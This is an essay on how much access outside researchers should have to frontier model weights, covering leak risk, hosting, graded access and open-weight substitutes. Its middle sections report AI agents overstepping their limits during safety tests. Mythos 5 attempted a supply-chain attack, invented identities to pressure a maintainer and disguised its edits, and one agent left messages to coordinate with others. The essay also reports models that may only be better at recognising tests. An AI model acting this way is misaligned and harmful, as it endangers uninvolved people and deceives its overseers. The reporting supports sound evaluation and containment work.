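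One objection to narrowing access is that attackers will soon have an equally good model anyway. *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, a Risky Business security newsletter, makes this case. It describes the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as believing that nobody can still keep AI's offensive hacking abilities away from bad actors, and it agrees with them. If so, a leak only gives attackers such a model a few months early.

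The best reply is that a few months matter a great deal in security, because defenders use them to fix flaws. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment with GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download. The model turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An open model could already exploit a gap much shorter than a few months.

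Both sides have a point, and together their arguments suggest basing access on how far a model is ahead of the best one attackers can already get, rather than on its capability. The extra harm from a leak depends on that lead. Leaking a model well over a danger threshold adds little harm if an equally capable one is free to download. On this view, a company should restrict access most when a model is new and loosen the restrictions as the models available to attackers catch up, even though the model's own capability hasn't changed.

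### What each extra holder adds

Security teams worry about how many groups have their own copy of the weights because each additional copy raises the chance of a leak. If, for illustration, each group had an independent 0.5% chance of leaking its copy in any year, the chance of at least one leak that year among *n* groups would be 1 − 0.995ⁿ. That is about 4.9% for 10 groups and about 18% for 40.

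In practice, some groups would be less careful than others. If one of the 10 had a 5% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak across all 10 would rise to about 9.2%, and a thief would target that group. However, if several groups relied on the same faulty software, their leaks would tend to happen together, so the chance of at least one leak in a given year would be lower than the formula gives.

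Past leaks support the worry about copies. In both leaks that RAND cites, the weights appear to have leaked through outsiders who legitimately had copies. In 2023, someone posted Meta's model online about a week after it was announced, while Meta was sharing it with approved researchers. Mistral's chief executive blamed the 2024 leak on an employee of an early customer.

The calculation changes if the weights never leave the company. Researchers can then leak only what the company's system lets out, so this example assumes each group adds a 0.02% chance of theft. A flaw in the shared system would affect everyone who uses it, and the last row below allows 0.5% a year for that new risk. These rates are also invented.

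| Arrangement | Yearly chance of a leak, 10 groups | Yearly chance of a leak, 40 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Each group holds a copy | 4.9% | 18% |
| The company hosts the work | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| The company hosts the work, and the shared system may have a flaw | 0.7% | 1.3% |

On these numbers, hosting 40 groups is safer than giving copies to 10. A company worried about leaks would therefore reduce the risk more by hosting researchers than by giving copies to fewer of them. The weights could still leak through the company's own staff or systems, whether or not outsiders have access.

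The company can test a system it hosts and shut it down, which it can't do with 40 copies in 40 places. This favors hosting even though nobody knows whether it cuts the risk 25-fold, and a hosted system built in a hurry might be riskier than a well-run university cluster.

### The UK institute's July test

The calculation covers leaks, but an outsider can also cause an accident with a model that hasn't been stolen. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a serious accident of this kind in July 2026.

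AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise that compared two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an AI agent has to complete a hacking task such as finding protected data. The institute ran seven models a total of 122 times. For these runs, it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as a trusted tester can, and left the agents connected to the internet so that they could download tools.

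Between 25 and 28 July, agents took action against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, hiding malicious code in software that other people would install. It proposed a harmful change to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It then researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly questioned the change, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

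One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts it had left behind.

A maintainer refused the malicious code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. But the institute had not been watching the agents as they worked, and its security team noticed only on 28 July, when general monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network. The team then stopped every run within about an hour.

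In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible unless the agent went outside its limits, but agents overstepped even in runs where they had what they needed. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against real people. AISI had accepted that risk with earlier, weaker models and admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as the models improved.

The institute and Anthropic published separate investigations on 23 October. Anthropic found that the 17 actions by Mythos 5 occurred in 9 of its 43 runs. It called the behavior severe (Arghire, 2026, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*).

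To find out whether Mythos 5 had understood that its target was a real person, the institute's researchers replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet connection (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They started from a summary of the agent's work before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real human with no part in the test. Then they either let Mythos 5 carry on or asked it about the maintainer.

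With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. With a further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. It often gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for Claude in the project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use Claude.

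The team then built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how common this was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in 1% or less, and two of them never did.

### Outside access or poor isolation

At first, the incident seems to weaken the case for outside access. The institute had a version of Mythos 5 that ordinary customers could not get, and used it in a way that put strangers at risk. Most universities have far less money, staff and security expertise than the institute, so a university running the same test might well have done worse.

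Testing for the companies has gone wrong in similar ways, though. OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test the same summer, and Anthropic had four incidents in which Claude got into real outside systems. The blame for these incidents is mixed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), all four happened in test environments built by one outside partner. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it.

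The best evidence for the other side is Anthropic's search for further incidents, which covered roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from its own training and research, and found no other case as bad as those four. This suggests that Anthropic isolates its in-house work better than its partner did. But it doesn't show that companies in general are safer than outsiders, because OpenAI's most serious incident happened in-house, and nobody has published how many tests each kind of organisation runs without incident.

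In all of these incidents, a capable hacking agent had reduced safeguards and a way to reach the outside world. None involved a stolen model or a dishonest researcher. This suggests that the main problem was inadequate isolation, and AISI (2026) likewise concludes that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves. Anthropic said the UK incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate" capable agents (quoted in Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

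AISI's response shows that a tester can fix weaknesses in how it isolates its tests without giving up access. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests, and by 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet use, added live monitoring and reviewed how it designs tests. It could then resume most of its work, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The process took about two months and required help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A university couldn't count on getting that help.

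So the incident is a good reason to stop the university group from running hacking agents on its own network. It has little bearing on a study in which the model has no tools or internet connection, such as one where researchers read its activations while it answers questions.

Outsiders also helped reveal these problems. Anthropic missed the fourth incident in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, and found it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The institute published its own failure a week after discovering it. Its later experiments covered models from two companies, which would be hard for either company to do alone.

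Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for "several weeks" but paused its internal ones only briefly, according to a report carried by the US radio station WDEZ. The longer pause made sense for the partner whose environment had failed, but less sense for any partner whose tests had no internet connection.

The institute's access has since depended on more than its security record. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released the model in September without submitting it to the institute, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model. It's unclear why, though the institute's riskiest cyber tests were still on hold at the time. Later that month, the White House asked the leading companies to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri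 (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that access returned after 17 days and that the institute has no legal power to demand it.

By late October, the institute had tested Mythos 5.1 after all and found that it delivered malicious code in only 0.3% of runs. This was reassuring, but customers had already been using the model for weeks.

### Whether research value keeps up

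The case for narrowing depends most on the claim that, as capability rises, the value of outside research grows more slowly than the harm a leak could cause. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose outside study of a model prevents 100 units of harm, and a leak would cause 10,000. If the study adds a 0.5% chance of a leak, its expected harm is 50 units, which is less than the 100 it prevents, so the company should allow it.

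A later model would do ten times as much harm if it leaked, or 100,000 units. If the chance of a leak is still 0.5%, the expected harm from a study rises to 500 units.

- If the study prevents 300 units of harm, three times as much as before, the company should refuse.
- If it prevents 1,000 units, ten times as much, the company should still allow it.
- If it prevents only 300 units but the company hosts the work and cuts the chance of a leak to 0.05%, the expected cost falls back to 50 units. The company should allow it, and gains more from it than from the study of the older model.

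If harm and research value both rise with capability, whether access should narrow or widen depends on which rises faster and on how safely the researchers can work.

There are decent reasons to think research value lags. Many questions don't need the strongest model. A group with a new idea for a lie detector can do most of its work on a small one. Returns also fall as more groups study the same model, because the first few find the obvious flaws. But each new group with its own copy adds about as much risk as the last. So a company could reasonably conclude that it needs five outside teams rather than fifty.

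But some of the worst behavior appears only in the strongest models. OpenAI's models tried to deliver malicious code in 0%, 7% and 32% of the institute's simulated challenges, in order of release from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. A researcher who had studied only GPT-5.5 would have had no reason to expect this. Extrapolating from one model to the next would also have been unreliable, since the rate in Anthropic's models rose from 8% in Opus 4.8 to 60% in Mythos 5, then fell to almost nothing in its successors.

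That fall gives another reason for deeper access. The newer Claude models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that their alignment was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether these models behave better or are only better at recognising tests. Astra may also not have behaved as it would in a real system, because in 89% of its runs it wrote in its reasoning that the results from its tools were fabricated.

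A tester who sees only a model's answers can't detect any of this. The institute's team could read the models' full reasoning, which they call "crucial" to understanding the incident. Even the full reasoning may not be enough, because it may not match what drives a model's behavior, and the team had no information about how the companies had trained the models. As models get better at spotting tests, researchers therefore learn less from ordinary access, and activations and training records become more valuable.

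On balance, the evidence doesn't support a general claim that research value lags. Value probably does lag when a group runs a standard test that many others have already run, or does work that could be done just as well on an older model, but probably not when a small number of skilled teams look for behavior that is new in the strongest models.

### Proposals for graded access

Well before any company declared a model over a danger threshold, researchers were proposing ways to give outsiders more access without handing over the weights. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, suggested research APIs with functions that ordinary customers don't get. In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that a rigorous audit needs white-box access, and that companies could limit the danger of granting it with technical, physical and legal safeguards.

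The proposals from 2026 divide access into levels. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues describe three levels for testing dangerous capabilities. At the lowest, evaluators can only query the model and are told little about it. The middle level adds partial access to the model's inner workings and substantial information, and the highest gives full white-box access and comprehensive information. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits, from a short audit of a system to continuous checks that would hold up even if a company tried to deceive its auditors. They want the most advanced developers to aim for a higher level than the rest, which is close to the opposite of narrowing access.

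RAND and these researchers disagree less than they seem to. RAND mainly wants companies to keep fewer copies of the weights and let fewer people reach them. It also recommends hardening the interfaces through which people use a model, and hiring outside teams to attack a company's defences. A research API that gives out activations but not weights could satisfy both RAND and the researchers, if the interface is good enough.

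There are three main ways to give outsiders deep access without giving them a copy.

| Arrangement | Depth | Cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to the company's offices | Potentially full access to the model on the company's machines, for a short time | Travel, supervision and desks for every group | Visitors may pick up trade secrets, and a short visit can miss a great deal |
| Secure remote environment | Activations, hosted fine-tuning and approved code | Expensive to build, then cheap for each extra group | Hijacked accounts, slow reconstruction of the model, and flaws that affect every user |
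| Evaluators placed inside the company | Internal data, documents and staff, but not always the model | Skilled people for months at a time | Leaks of confidential plans, and evaluators who grow too close to the company |

A secure remote environment would suit the university group best, because most of its requests concern the model, which it would need months to study. Visits are better for a single sensitive experiment. Placing evaluators inside the company works well for checking the company's claims, as METR's study of research speed at Anthropic showed. However, METR did that work without trying the unreleased models.

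None of these arrangements guarantees isolation. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test that OpenAI itself was running, so holding a visitor's experiment in a company's office does not make it safer. A hacking test needs a sealed environment wherever the researchers work.

The investigation of the July incident used a simple form of graded access. A few researchers at the institute and at Anthropic could read the complete transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed. The institute also agreed to share the transcripts with METR for an independent review. Grading access is easier with transcripts than with a live model, but a company could do the same with activations by letting two or three named people handle the raw data while the rest of the group works from summaries.

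### The comparison with high-containment laboratories

Biologists face a similar problem with dangerous pathogens, and they still study the worst ones. At the highest of four biosafety levels, which covers viruses such as Ebola, scientists typically wear sealed suits with their own air supply and leave through a chemical shower. The world has only a few dozen of these laboratories. As the danger rises, fewer laboratories can do the work and the precautions increase, but qualified visitors can still take part.

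A government might also decide which researchers get access, much as the US government vets people who handle the most dangerous pathogens. Nobody owns Ebola, so a scientist studying it doesn't need permission from a company whose sales could suffer from the results. The university group would need such permission from the developer to study a frontier model.

Accidents happen even in high-containment work. SARS infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, after the main outbreak had ended. These cases support the view that every extra site adds risk, and are a reason to prefer a few good facilities to many average ones.

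The comparison fails in several respects. Unlike a virus, a model can plan, and Mythos 5 invented people to help it. A model may also behave differently when it is being studied, which a pathogen doesn't do. Biologists have had decades to learn which precautions work, whereas RAND judged in 2024 that its highest level of security for model weights was not yet possible. Finally, a frontier model is usually a product with many users. A company that sells a filtered version to the public but calls the model too dangerous for a supervised academic has to explain why filters are sufficient for the public and supervision isn't sufficient for the academic.

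### Open-weight models as substitutes

The university group could download an open-weight model such as GLM 5.3 without asking anyone. Whether that model is a good substitute depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open models trail closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had matched Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

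Epoch AI found a similar gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, averaging four months in the first part of 2026. The gap may be wider in hacking. In July, the UK's AISI reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two leading open models were about level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. It had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

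The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may have trained on some of the public questions, which would make open models look closer than they are.

The three-month figure may understate how far open models lag. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, and the group wants to study some models before release. Faster progress also makes each month of lag matter more. If models now improve twice as fast as they did a year or two ago, as METR estimated for Anthropic on well-specified tasks, a three-month lag covers as much progress as a six-month lag did then.

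Open models have one advantage for measuring dangerous abilities. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. SaferAI could therefore test it without applying for an exemption or removing any refusals. For the same reason, SaferAI would learn almost nothing from GLM-5.2 about how well Claude's or GPT's refusals work.

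| Finding on an open model | Would it carry over to a stronger closed model? |
|---|---|
| The model can do a dangerous task | Probably. A stronger model with its safeguards off can usually do it too. |
| The model can't do a dangerous task | No. The closed model may be months ahead. |
| A method for reading activations works | Partly. The method may transfer, but the group has to test it again on the new model. |
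| Fine-tuning removes refusals easily | Partly. The weakness is common, but a company can restrict fine-tuning and add a guard. |
| The model deceives people at a certain rate | No. Rates differ enormously, even between versions from one company. |
| A jailbreak gets past the safeguards | Rarely. Each company trains its own refusals and classifiers. |

The row on deception matters most for safety research. In the institute's challenges, Mythos 5 attempted the final step of an attack at a rate of 60%, against 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Since two successive versions from the same company can differ this much, a rate measured on Kimi is a poor guide to either.

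Cost is another limit. A model on the scale of Ergo, with about 1.1 trillion weights, needs over a terabyte of memory even at one byte per weight. Many university groups would have to rent the hardware or use a smaller model, which would put them further behind.

The arguments for and against narrowing access are both weaker when people can download a close substitute for the model. Researchers lose less when a company refuses them access, but the refusal also protects the public less, because attackers can use the substitute too. In a new model's first months, there is no close substitute. A leak would do the most additional harm then, and outside researchers could learn the most that nobody could learn elsewhere.

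The university group can still make a smaller request by starting with an open model. It could build its lie detector on Kimi, settle the method and test questions in advance, and then ask a company to run the finished detector on the company's strongest model for a few days. The group would receive one score per answer and no weights. The company could check the request in an afternoon. The group couldn't explore the closed model freely, and would probably miss any behavior it hadn't thought to look for.
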